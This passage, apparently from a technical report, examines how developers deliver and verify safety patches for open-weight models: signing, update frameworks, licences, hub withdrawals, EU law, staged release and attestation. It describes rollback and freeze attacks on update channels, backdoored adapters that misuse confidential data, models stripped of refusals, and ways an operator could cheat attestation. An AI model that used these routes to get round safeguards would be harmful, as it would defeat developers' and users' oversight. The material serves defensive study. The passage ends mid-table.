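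Zhao and colleagues had better results with successive patches. They patched Llama-2-7B-Chat against drug abuse, then animal abuse, then misinformation. Averaged over the three steps, the rate of harmful answers fell from 24.76% to 8.38%, and refusals on XSTest fell from 8% to 4.33%. This is an easier test, since all three patches address harmful content and none targets something as different as pronoun use. A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading on its own. A competing method, NPO, produced no harmful answers but refused 99.47% of the harmless prompts.

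Separate patches also multiply the versions to test. If operators can install or skip each one, three patches produce eight versions of the model, and ten produce 1,024. A developer can avoid this by making each patch cumulative, so that it replaces all earlier ones and each release has only one version to test. For prefixes, the developer retrains a single prefix each time, which also preserved the earlier fixes better than stacking did. For a written policy, the developer reissues the whole text and reruns every past case against it.

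A developer cannot run these tests on derivatives it has never seen, but it can publish its test prompts with the patch so that operators can compare their models before and after installing it. Han and Takahashi consider this comparison necessary for releases where safety matters a great deal, at least on harmful requests and preferably on all four of their measures. They accept installing the adapter without testing only when the stakes are lower or as a stopgap until someone can audit the model.

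## Signing, versioning and delivering the patch

Suppose a developer has tested filter 1.4 and wants operators to install it in place of filter 1.3. An operator who finds the file on a download site needs to know whether the developer issued it, whether a newer version has replaced it, and whether it is meant for the model on his machine. A digital signature lets him check only whether the developer issued it.

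### Signing a model as one set of files

A released model is usually a folder containing the weights, often split across several files, along with settings and the table the software uses to divide text into tokens. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the whole folder with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the format works.

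The signing software hashes every file and lists the file names and hashes in a *manifest*. It then signs the manifest and stores the signature in a small separate file. This *detached* signature leaves the model's files unchanged. The software can hash portions of very large files in parallel.

To check a model, the software verifies the signature on the manifest, then recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model. The check succeeds on the signed folder and fails after someone deletes one settings file. Red Hat also explains that signing each file separately would be weaker, because every file could pass its own check even if the files came from different versions and did not work together.

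The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that operators check a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. The second check catches changes made on the operator's disk after the first.

### The signer's identity and the public log

An attacker can sign a file too, so the operator has to specify whose signature to accept. The reference software, documented in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), has no default signer and requires a public key, a certificate or the name of an account.

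The account option uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. The developer has no long-lived secret key to store, but anyone who takes over the account can sign as the developer.

Sigstore also records each signature in a public log whose existing entries cannot be changed. The checking software confirms that the model's signature is in the log, and the developer can search the log for signatures it did not make. Google, which helped build the software, says a public log prevents an attacker from secretly giving one user a different signed model from the one everyone else receives.

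The log makes a forged signature discoverable but does not block it, so someone has to monitor the log. In October 2025 Sigstore was still developing a tool to automate the monitoring. The log also keeps a lasting public record of the signer's identity, which hobbyists who publish derivatives under a pseudonym may not want. They can sign with an ordinary key instead, but would lose the log's protection.

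### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, lists Google's model-sharing site Kaggle as another adopter.

Signing is far from universal. In September 2026 Red Hat complained that people virus-scan programs and sign other software packages, but do neither for files in safetensors, a common format for weights and adapters. That seems exaggerated given NVIDIA's catalogue, but probably not by much for adapters that people share informally.

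One model with a "Signed" badge in NVIDIA's catalogue is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose signature users check against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but not that the copy matches the one Meta released.

Users usually have to check the signature as a separate step. An NVIDIA user installs the signing tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches the certificate and runs a command. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the tools leave users to enforce verification when they deploy a model. It introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The add-on stops a program from starting if its model fails the check. It was still at an early "alpha" stage and covered only programs that the operator had labelled for checking.

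In April 2025 Google was still planning to build signature checks into model-sharing sites and machine-learning frameworks, so Transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama, four common programs for running open models, may not check signatures by default. An operator can test this by changing a harmless setting in a copy of a signed model and seeing whether the program still loads it.

### What a valid signature misses

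A signature remains valid after the developer finds a flaw in the signed filter. Filter 1.3, for example, still has a valid signature after the developer discovers that it misses Portuguese requests for poisons, so an attacker who controls a download site can serve that version without forging anything.

The simplest attack is *rollback*, in which the attacker offers filter 1.3 as if it were the latest version. In a *freeze* attack, he keeps sending last month's list of updates, so the operator never learns that 1.4 exists. In a *mix-and-match* attack, he combines parts from different releases, such as the classifier from 1.4 and the written policy from 1.3. An OMS manifest prevents mixing within one signed folder, but a developer who signs the model, classifier and policy separately needs another record of which versions belong together.

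OMS does not yet solve these problems. Its manifest has space for extra information, but Maruseac and colleagues listed version numbers as something they still planned to add. A version number would help only if the operator's software kept a record of the last one it had accepted.

### How The Update Framework keeps patches current

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for secure software updates that addresses all three attacks. Work on it began in late 2009 and drew on the update system of Tor, the anonymity network. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) set out the problem in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*. They found that existing update systems had little or no defence against the theft of a signing key, and that such thefts had already put millions of users at risk.

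TUF divides the signing work between four *roles*, each with its own keys:

- The *targets* role signs the list of files that operators may install, with each file's length and hash.
- The *snapshot* role signs a record of the current version number of every targets list.
- The *timestamp* role signs a short statement containing the hash of the current snapshot. A server renews it automatically and often.
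- The *root* role signs the list of keys that belong to each role, including its own.

Each signed file has a version number and an expiry date. The *client*, the program that fetches updates on the operator's machine, stores the latest files it has accepted. TUF can require several signatures for a role, such as two from a set of three keys, so that one stolen key is not enough to forge a file.

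| Attack | How it would affect filter 1.4 | TUF's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The attacker offers 1.3 with its genuine signature | The client refuses any list with a lower version number than the one it has stored |
| Freeze | The attacker hides the existence of 1.4 | The old timestamp expires, and the client reports a possible attack |
| Mix-and-match | The attacker combines the 1.4 classifier with the 1.3 policy | The snapshot fixes which versions belong together |
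| Stolen key | The attacker signs a filter of his own | The role requires several keys |

The expiry dates are the most awkward part for open models. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the constant re-signing by far the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses quite a narrow threat. Re-signing also requires the developer to run a signing server for as long as anyone uses the model. If the developer closes down, the last timestamp expires and every client starts reporting a possible freeze attack.

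TUF lets whoever builds the update system decide what the software does without a fresh timestamp. It could stop the model until one arrives, or keep running the model with the old filter and display a warning. Stopping would make an open model depend on the developer's server. A warning avoids that dependence but lets an attacker keep an operator who ignores it on filter 1.3. The warning seems the better default for a model that people may use for many years, with the stricter setting available to operators such as hospitals.

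Expiry also depends on an accurate clock. TUF's specification lists users with wrong clocks as an open problem, and a machine without an internet connection is especially likely to have the wrong time. Such a machine can still receive patches on a memory stick, as long as the stick also carries the current signed lists.

### Moving from filter 1.3 to filter 1.4

Suppose an operator has model 1.0 with filter 1.3, which arrived with version 13 of the developer's targets list. The developer now publishes version 14, which contains filter 1.4. A suitable manifest for the patch would have these fields:

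| Field | Value for this patch | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| List version | 14 | Identifies older lists |
| Expiry date | Three months after signing | Limits how long anyone can use the list to hide a newer one |
| File names, lengths and hashes | Classifier, written policy and settings | Reveals altered or incomplete files |
| Patch version | 1.4, replacing 1.0 to 1.3 | Shows that no earlier patch is needed |
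| Base model | A single hash covering all the files of model 1.0 | Identifies the model the developer tested |
| Other requirements | Message format and oldest supported serving software | Prevents a genuine filter from running incorrectly |
| Test record | Hash of the published test prompts and results | Lets the operator repeat the tests |
| Signatures | Two of the developer's three targets keys | Shows that the developer approved the list |

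TUF has standard fields for the list version, expiry date, files and signatures. The developer can put the rest, including the required base model, in a field called "custom". TUF protects this field with the same signatures but does not interpret it, so the developer has to write the code that compares the required base model with the installed one.

Other update systems use similar fields. *Tool release metadata v1*, from the open-source project Morphir, adds the project's own information to TUF's signed lists. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model*, a 2021 draft from the IETF, the main internet standards body, covers device software. It requires a sequence number that always increases and includes a vendor identifier to distinguish products with the same name.

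The client then makes its checks in this order:

1. **Root keys.** The client looks for a newer root file. It accepts one only if the version number is exactly one higher and enough of both the old and the new root keys have signed it. It repeats this until it has the latest file, then checks that the file has not expired.
2. **Timestamp.** The client checks the signature, version number and expiry date. If the version number has not changed, there is no update and the client stops.
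3. **Snapshot.** The client compares the snapshot's hash with the one in the timestamp and checks the signature. It confirms that no list has a lower version number than before and that the snapshot has not expired.
4. **Targets list.** The client confirms that this is version 14, as recorded in the snapshot, that two targets keys have signed it and that it has not expired.
5. **Compatibility.** The developer's added code compares the installed model and serving software with the requirements.
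6. **Download.** The client downloads the files, stopping if they exceed the stated length, and compares their hashes with the list.
7. **Loading.** Each time the system starts, it checks the hashes of the model and filter on disk before loading them.

The version comparison in step 3 blocks a return to filter 1.3 even if an attacker has stolen the timestamp and snapshot keys. The attacker can sign a new snapshot that points to version 13 of the targets list, which has genuine signatures and may not have expired. But the client rejects this snapshot because the one it has already stored points to version 14. An attacker without stolen keys fails at step 2, because the old timestamp they reuse has a lower version number than the stored one.

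This protection has some limits. TUF compares versions of lists, not versions of filters, so the client could still install filter 1.3 unless the developer removes it from version 14 of the list. The client also has to remember which version of the list it last accepted. A new machine, or one restored from an old backup, has no record of version 14 and depends on expiry dates to reject version 13.

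Coding mistakes can also remove rollback protection. Cybersecurity Help, which catalogues software flaws, describes a Go-language implementation of TUF that handled rollback checks incorrectly for every role except root, so attackers could make clients install older software. A developer should offer version 13 to a test machine that already has version 14 and confirm that the machine refuses it.

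Developers sometimes need to restore the previous version. OpenAI did this in response to GPT-4o's flattery, and the developer of filter 1.4 might need to if it blocks too many harmless requests. Rollback protection still allows this if the developer reissues the files from 1.3 as filter 1.5, in version 15 of the list.

All of these checks help operators who are willing to use them, but they help negligent operators only if the software runs them automatically. A hostile operator can bypass them, and they do not prove to anyone else which filter is running.

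### When the update channel carries the attack

An update channel lets a developer, or an attacker who gains control of the channel, quickly change many copies of a model. Operators are also likely to promptly install anything labelled an urgent safety patch.

An encrypted connection to the developer's server does not solve this. LWN, a Linux news site, reported from a talk on securing updates for cars that the key that identifies the server has to be on the server, so an intruder there can take over the key too. TUF keeps every important key offline and leaves only low-risk keys on connected machines. The damage then depends on which keys the attacker has. The table assumes the attacker also controls the download server.

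| Stolen keys | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new patches until the current snapshot expires |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide new patches until the current targets list expires |
| One targets key, where the role needs two | Nothing with that key alone |
| Two targets keys, plus timestamp and snapshot | Send a hostile patch to every operator who trusts the channel |
| Enough root keys to meet the requirement | Replace all the other keys and take over the channel |

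In the fourth case, the root key holders can still regain control by signing a new root file that lists replacement keys. This protects clients that receive the new file from further hostile patches, but does not undo the patches already installed. If an attacker has enough root keys, TUF advises assuming that the attacker has taken over the affected machines and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

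Rollback protection also makes possible a *fast-forward* attack, in which an attacker uses stolen keys to publish lists with very high version numbers, so that clients reject the developer's next genuine patch as old. TUF handles this by having clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot when the root role replaces the keys for those files.

A developer can limit the damage further by giving different teams permission to sign different files. The team that writes policies might have keys that work only for policy files, so a thief who stole those keys could not use them to send out an adapter. Some proposals for AI chips would similarly require several parties to approve new firmware. These arrangements take staff and secure hardware, which a small developer may not have. The TUF specification allows a single key for everything but describes this as insecure.

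These measures do not help if the approved patch is itself harmful. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) points out that signatures and records of a model's origin do not rule out malicious intent by its developer. The developer may also have signed a harmful file by mistake. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) notes that a file can match its signed hash exactly and still contain a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

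Adapters are a particular concern because they are small and easy to share, and a person can't tell what one does by reading its weights. Red Hat reproduced a demonstration in which a hostile adapter behaved normally on ordinary requests but misused confidential information when it appeared. Routine tests of the adapter's usefulness would probably have missed the misuse.

Red Hat recommends keeping approved adapters in a private store and identifying each one by its hash, because the file behind a label such as "latest" can change. It also recommends signing adapters and testing them with prompts designed to reveal hidden behaviour. vLLM can load a new adapter while the model is running, but its developers leave this feature off by default and warn against using it outside local development. Red Hat advises operators to load approved adapters only at startup. This means restarting the model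 to install an adapter patch, a minor inconvenience that removes an easy route of attack.

Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks the signatures, origin and scan results of a model or adapter before it enters an organisation's systems. The gate then allows the file, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. They have not yet published measurements of how well this works or how much it delays installation. The delay matters for safety patches because operators remain exposed to the original flaw while they test the fix.

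This risk also depends on which part the patch replaces. An operator can compare two versions of a written policy in a few minutes and see what has changed, but with a new classifier, prefix or adapter, he has to rely on tests and on trust in the developer. This is another reason to make an emergency patch by changing the policy when that will fix the problem.

### Derivatives and the broken link to the original

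Suppose an operator runs a compressed copy of model 1.0. Compression has changed the weights, so their hash no longer matches the base model's hash in the manifest, and step 5 rejects filter 1.4. The filter would probably have worked, because it handles only text. But a hash mismatch shows only that the files differ, not whether the cause was harmless compression or an edit that removed the model's refusals.

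A developer can reduce this problem by listing the hashes of popular derivatives it has tested. For an unknown derivative, the client could offer a filter with a warning but refuse to install a prefix, since a prefix depends on the model's weights.

CoSAI proposes that anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a model sign the result as a new model. That person can add a *provenance* claim, which records the original model, the process that changed it and who is making the claim. CoSAI calls a linked series of such signatures *signature chaining*. With a complete chain, a client could trace the compressed copy back to model 1.0 and find the patches intended for that family. In September 2025, however, the OMS software did not support signed provenance records, which CoSAI described as an aim for future releases.

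Such records would help the developer find affected derivatives and contact their makers, and help an operator who discovers a flaw trace its source. But a signature on a provenance claim only proves who made the claim, not that it is true. CoSAI expects users to stop trusting people who make false claims, which works only after someone has discovered the falsehood. Anyone with the original can check claims about some kinds of compression by repeating the process and comparing the hashes, but fine-tuning is much harder to reproduce exactly.

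Provenance also requires every maker in the chain to take part. People who repackage models stripped of their safeguards have little reason to sign a truthful history, and if one of them omits it, the provenance record stops at that point.

Even a complete and accurate provenance chain can only help an operator choose which patch to try first. Han and Takahashi knew the origin of every derivative they patched, and some still got worse.

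## Getting the patch installed on copies already in use

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that updates to open weights work only if the people building on the weights choose to adopt the updates. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

Without special hardware, developers can require updates in the licence, build an updater into the software or ask download sites to withdraw old versions. They can also delay releasing the weights until they have found more of the flaws. Governments can require updates by law.

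### Why coverage overstates the benefit

Suppose there are 100,000 copies of a model, and hostile operators run 1,000 of them. The developer issues a better filter. The other operators install it on 90% of their 99,000 copies, and the hostile operators install it on none. The filter is then on 89,100 copies, and the developer can truthfully announce 89% coverage.

How much the patch reduces misuse depends on who was responsible for the misuse. Say each hostile copy produces 100 harmful answers a month, and every ten of the other copies produce one between them. That makes 100,000 harmful answers a month from hostile operators and 9,900 from everyone else. Even if the new filter never fails, it prevents 90% of the 9,900, or 8,910 answers, which reduces total misuse by about 8%.

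In general, if hostile copies account for a share *h* of the misuse, a perfect filter reduces it by 0.9 × (1 − *h*):

| Share of misuse from hostile copies | Coverage | Reduction in misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 89% |
| 50% | 89% | 45% |
| 91% (the example above) | 89% | 8% |
| 99% | 89% | 0.9% |

The reduction in misuse equals coverage only in the first row, where hostile operators misuse the model no more than anyone else. In the third row, installing the filter on more copies hardly helps. If every operator except the hostile ones installed it, coverage would rise to 99%, but the reduction in misuse would rise to only 9%.

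The real figure may be worse because stripped copies spread. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove safeguards, since they can download a version that someone more capable has already stripped. The developer may not count these copies. If only 90,000 copies contact its update server and 89,100 of them install the filter, the developer's records show 99% coverage.

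Coverage is a better guide to accidental harm, such as bad medical advice to someone who asked in good faith. The developer should still weight copies by use, because one copy behind a busy website may answer more questions than thousands on laptops.

### Licences that require the latest version

CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) is the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Clause 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that breaks the licence, and to update the model electronically. It also requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model."

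This duty suits safety patches poorly. The licence defines the "Model" as learnt weights and parameters and treats the accompanying code separately, so a new checkpoint would clearly be a new version of the Model, but a new filter or written policy might not be. The duty can also disappear from derivatives. Anyone who redistributes a modified model must pass on the list of forbidden uses and a copy of the licence, but can otherwise set different terms.

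Google briefly had a similar rule for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. When Gemma came out in February 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that it required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". He objected that a major benefit of running your own model is that updates can't break prompts you have carefully tested. He also found the Stable Diffusion wording in the licence for BigScience's models.

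By 1 April 2024, Google had removed the duty to update from its *Gemma Terms of Use*, so running an old version was no longer a breach in itself. On updates, the terms said only that Google may update Gemma from time to time. The April 2026 terms, which cover the models before Gemma 4, keep that statement and Google's right to restrict use remotely. Google can also end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and the user must then delete every copy and derivative.

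Google also gave up these powers for the newest models in the family. *Gemma 4* (2026) announced their release under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no duty to update and no right to restrict use remotely. According to Willison's *Inkling* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines chose the same licence for Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters. Other leading open models have their own licences, which an operator would need to check individually.

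It is unclear whether any developer has ever enforced an update clause. The drafters of the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* argue that use restrictions deter people even when nobody is actively enforcing them, because enforcement is always possible. They also warn that written restrictions may not be enough to prevent some misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) considers licences for open models hard to enforce, and cites reports that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use despite an explicit ban.

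A legal right to restrict a model remotely doesn't give the developer the technical means to do it. If a copy runs on a machine with no connection to the developer, the developer has to find the operator and go to court to enforce that right. An update clause might persuade a company whose lawyers read licences to install the patch. The travel agency with the forgotten filter would probably never notice the clause, and the man who wanted instructions for poisons is unlikely to obey it, since he has already broken more serious rules.

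Required updates mainly burden willing operators, who can no longer stay on a version they have tested. A developer could reduce this burden by requiring updates only to the filter and letting operators keep the same weights. Willison's objection would still apply to some extent, since a new filter can block requests that the old one allowed.

### Updates that install themselves

Google's Chrome browser can download a small language model, Gemini Nano, to the user's computer, and Apple supplies one with its operating systems. The weights are on the user's device, but the vendor also makes the software that runs them, so it can send a new model or filter as an ordinary software update without the user having to do anything.

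Automatic updates are therefore the most promising method for reaching negligent operators. In the example of 100,000 copies, 9,900 belonged to people who weren't hostile but never installed the filter. An updater that is on by default could reach most of those copies, except those on machines that are offline or too old.

How much the user can refuse depends on the vendor. According to Google's general terms of service, software on a device sometimes updates automatically, and some services let users adjust this. These terms cover Google's software as a whole and don't specify whether Google can change a safety filter for Gemini Nano separately from the model, or whether a user can accept one and refuse the other. Anyone judging a vendor's claim about such a system should ask about both, and about how long a disconnected device keeps using an old filter.

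Developers of open models usually lack this kind of control because other people write the programs that run their models. OpenAI can publish a better filter for gpt-oss, but an operator may be running the model in llama.cpp or vLLM. To make updates automatic, either the makers of those programs would have to build in an updater, or the developer would have to persuade operators to use its own deployment bundle. The updater would check signatures and version numbers before loading anything.

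The model stays more open if the operator can turn the updater off. A researcher needs to keep a model unchanged to repeat an experiment, and a hospital may not want its server to contact an outside company. But a hostile operator can also turn the updater off, and if he couldn't, he could move the weights to a program without one. Automatic updates therefore do little about the 1,000 hostile copies.

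### What a model hub can withdraw

A *model hub* (a site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face) can withdraw a flawed model, replace its files with a corrected version, or put a warning on its page.

Replacing the files under a model's existing name can reach operators who never read notices, because a program that fetches the newest files each time it starts will pick up the corrected version automatically. Operators who pin the exact version by its hash, as Red Hat advises for adapters, have to update the hash by hand when a patch comes out.

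A warning on the model's download page reaches people who return to that page. If the hub requires an account for downloads, it can also write to everyone who downloaded the flawed version, though not to people who got a copy from someone else.

Withdrawing a model affects only new downloads and depends on the hub finding every version. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays a November 2026 investigation by the AI news site Transformer. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. Its content policy forbids models intended for breaking into systems or writing malicious code.

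In early October, Hugging Face withdrew a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same account, labelled unrestricted or stripped of safeguards, stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that its maker claimed would refuse only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative that it claimed had produced ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. The uploaders may be exaggerating. But in tests attributed to the AI company Anthropic, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and obeyed every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

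Hugging Face has had similar trouble with adapters for making fake nude images of real people. It removed some after journalists reported them in 2025, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that many others remained. Most of the users from the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts.

The hub has more control over models that run on its own computers. Hugging Face's Spaces let people try models through a web page, so a filter there would protect every visitor without anyone downloading a patch. But Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, which found that only 3% of the Spaces it examined moderated their output. When AI Forensics asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a woman in a picture,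 seven did so.

Stricter withdrawal would also affect legitimate users such as security researchers. The developer of Heretic, a tool for removing safeguards, told Transformer that legitimate research accounts for most of the demand.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants governments to go further and ban models that fail a safety review. He argues that most people download weights from hubs or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach the companies that provide either service. He also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. Both may be right, because a ban would make a dangerous model harder for a casual user to find and run but would do little about someone who already has the file and can run it on their own computer.

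### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model, because open weights are hard to monitor after release.

The Act exempts many open-source models from some of its documentation duties, but not models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of these models must evaluate and attack-test them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if they publish the weights. Anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risks becomes responsible for the modified version as its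 provider. These duties may lead a developer to produce a patch, but they don't oblige an operator to install it.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to a duty to update. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers of digital products to fix security flaws and provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Where appropriate, updates should install automatically by default, and users must be able to opt out. Makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

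Free and open-source software falls outside the Act if nobody supplies it as part of a business. The Act is less clear about how it treats a company that publishes weights for free but earns money from related services, or whether a weights file on its own counts as a product. A filter that misses requests for poisons may not have a "vulnerability" under the Act, which defines the term as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit.

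The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation from the maker. A maker can be liable if a product became unsafe because it lacked an update that was within the maker's control. The directive doesn't require updates, and it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

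These two laws will probably matter most to companies that build open models into products they sell. If the travel agency had bought its booking assistant from a software firm, that firm would have a legal reason to keep the filter current, and the agency wouldn't need to read any notices. The laws help much less with a copy that the agency's contractor downloaded and set up himself.

In the United States, MacCarthy reports that the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models altogether.

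### Finding flaws before release

A developer can avoid some of these problems by finding flaws before anyone has a copy. In July 2026 Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposed opening access in stages. A small group first uses the model through the company's servers, then the public does, and the company publishes the weights only if the evidence supports doing so.

Different groups look for different problems. Early access lets defenders find weaknesses and repair their own systems, and vetted defenders can fine-tune the model to build protective tools. Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internal workings, which is how earlier researchers discovered the refusal direction. Monitored public access then shows how ordinary people misuse the model.

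Hosted fine-tuning is an intermediate step in which users train the model on their own data while the weights stay with the company. This allows more misuse than only letting them send it questions, but the company can still watch for abuse, change the filters and revoke access.

Staged release lets the company patch the model for hostile operators as well as willing ones, because none of them has the weights yet. If a tester finds that the model helps with poisons when asked in Portuguese, the company can fix it for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery. The company loses this ability when it publishes the weights.

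To find a rare flaw, the developer needs it to appear during a trial and someone to recognise it, and it is more likely to appear when more people take part. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in a million. A closed trial with 200,000 conversations has about an 18% chance of producing it at least once, while a public trial with 5 million has a chance of over 99%.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, but the stripped versions still appeared on Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines doesn't expect refusals to survive release, so before publishing Inkling, it also fine-tuned a version to comply with harmful requests. It found that this version added no ability in biological, chemical,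 nuclear or cyber misuse beyond what existing open models offered.

The main objection to staged release is that delay also harms people. Tse and colleagues, who support staging for riskier models, list benefits that people get only from having the weights: clinics can keep patient data on their own machines, speakers of a neglected language can adapt the model themselves, and security teams can run the model without depending on a few companies. During the delay, these people must wait or send their data to the developer's servers.

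Another objection is that the developer decides who counts as a vetted researcher or defender. A well-known security firm will get early access more easily than a student in Nairobi, although the student may be the one who notices that the filter fails in Swahili. Publishing the selection rules and reserving places for outsiders would help, but the developer would still control the list.

Delay also achieves less when an equally capable model is already available to download. Thinking Machines relied on this argument in deciding to release Inkling. The argument is reasonable for one release, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

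Thinking Machines acknowledges that the stages of a release must move quickly, because defenders who practise on an outdated model learn less about current threats. As of July 2026, it had not specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would halt a release. Without such rules, outsiders have no good way to tell a careful delay from a decision to keep the model closed.

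## Proving which safety code is running

Suppose a school buys a homework assistant from a small company that runs an open model behind the developer's filter. The company says it has replaced filter 1.3 with filter 1.4. The school can't inspect the company's server to check. It can send a few requests in Portuguese to see whether the filter blocks them, but the company could switch back to the old filter an hour later.

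Remote attestation lets the school check the claim from a distance, using hardware that signs a statement about the code it has loaded. A purely mathematical alternative, the *zero-knowledge proof*, can show that a particular model produced an answer. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. At a thousandth of the speed, a three-second answer would take 50 minutes, so working systems use hardware instead.

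### From loading the code to checking the report

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the standard terms. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* checks that evidence, and the *relying party* decides what to do with the result. The verifier compares the evidence with *reference values*, the measurements that approved code should produce. Here the company's server is the attester, and the school's software can act as both verifier and relying party.

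The check has six steps:

1. **Loading.** The company starts an enclave containing the serving software and filter 1.4.
2. **Measurement.** The hardware hashes the code and settings at startup.
3. **Challenge.** The school's software sends a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once.
4. **Signed report.** The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the nonce. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip's manufacturer or the cloud provider.
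5. **Comparison.** The school's software checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the reference value for filter 1.4.
6. **Binding.** The software checks that the report belongs to the answer or connection in front of it.

Without the nonce, the company could save a report from when it ran filter 1.4 and keep presenting that report after going back to 1.3. Either the verifier or the relying party can create the nonce, and IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) leaves that choice to the system's builders. Whoever creates it, one of them has to confirm that the same nonce came back.

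Binding prevents the company from obtaining a genuine report from one machine and sending answers from another. Tinfoil, a company that runs open models in enclaves, ties the report to the encrypted connection. The enclave creates the connection's secret key, and the user's software checks that the key belongs to the enclave in the report. One report then covers a whole session. The company can instead put a hash of the answer into the report. This requires a new report for every answer, but a pupil can later show both to a parent, who can check them without having been part of the conversation.

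### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California apply attestation to a safety filter, which they call a guardrail. Their system is for *agents*, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It is meant to let an operator prove that an agent runs behind a particular guardrail without revealing the agent's instructions.

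The solution is to run the private agent inside a public program, or *wrapper*, that contains the guardrail and its settings. Every message and tool call to or from the agent passes through the wrapper. The enclave measures the wrapper at startup, before the wrapper loads the agent, so the measurement reveals nothing about the agent, and anyone with the wrapper's code can calculate the expected measurement.

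For a user's input *x* and the response *r*, the wrapper computes

$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$$

and asks the hardware for a signed report containing both *d* and the measurement *m*. The user receives the response and the report, and checks three things:

- that the signature leads back to the hardware platform;
- that *m* matches the measurement of the public wrapper;
- that *d* matches the hash of the question he asked and the answer he received.

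If all three match, the response came through that wrapper, and the wrapper's public code shows that it applies the guardrail. Once the user has the report, he can make these checks offline without the operator's cooperation.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. It runs in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. A small server inside the enclave is the agent's only route to the model, so the guardrail can inspect everything that passes between them. They tried a harmful-content guardrail based on Meta's Llama Guard 3 and another guardrail, Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims.

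They also connected an agent to the messaging service Telegram. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency and requests proof with the answer. The agent advises against it and offers the report. The proof is weaker in this chat version because the hash leaves out the question. An operator could obtain a report for "Yes, that dose is safe" in reply to a question about one medicine, then attach the same answer and report to a question about another. Including the question in the hash would make this switch detectable.

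### Delay, cost and simulated attacks

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. The checks caught every case. This confirms that the researchers implemented the hashes and signatures correctly, but these are the easiest attacks to detect, and none involves getting around the guardrail while leaving its code intact.

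The system slowed the agent noticeably:

| Task | Ordinary server | With Proof-of-Guardrail | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
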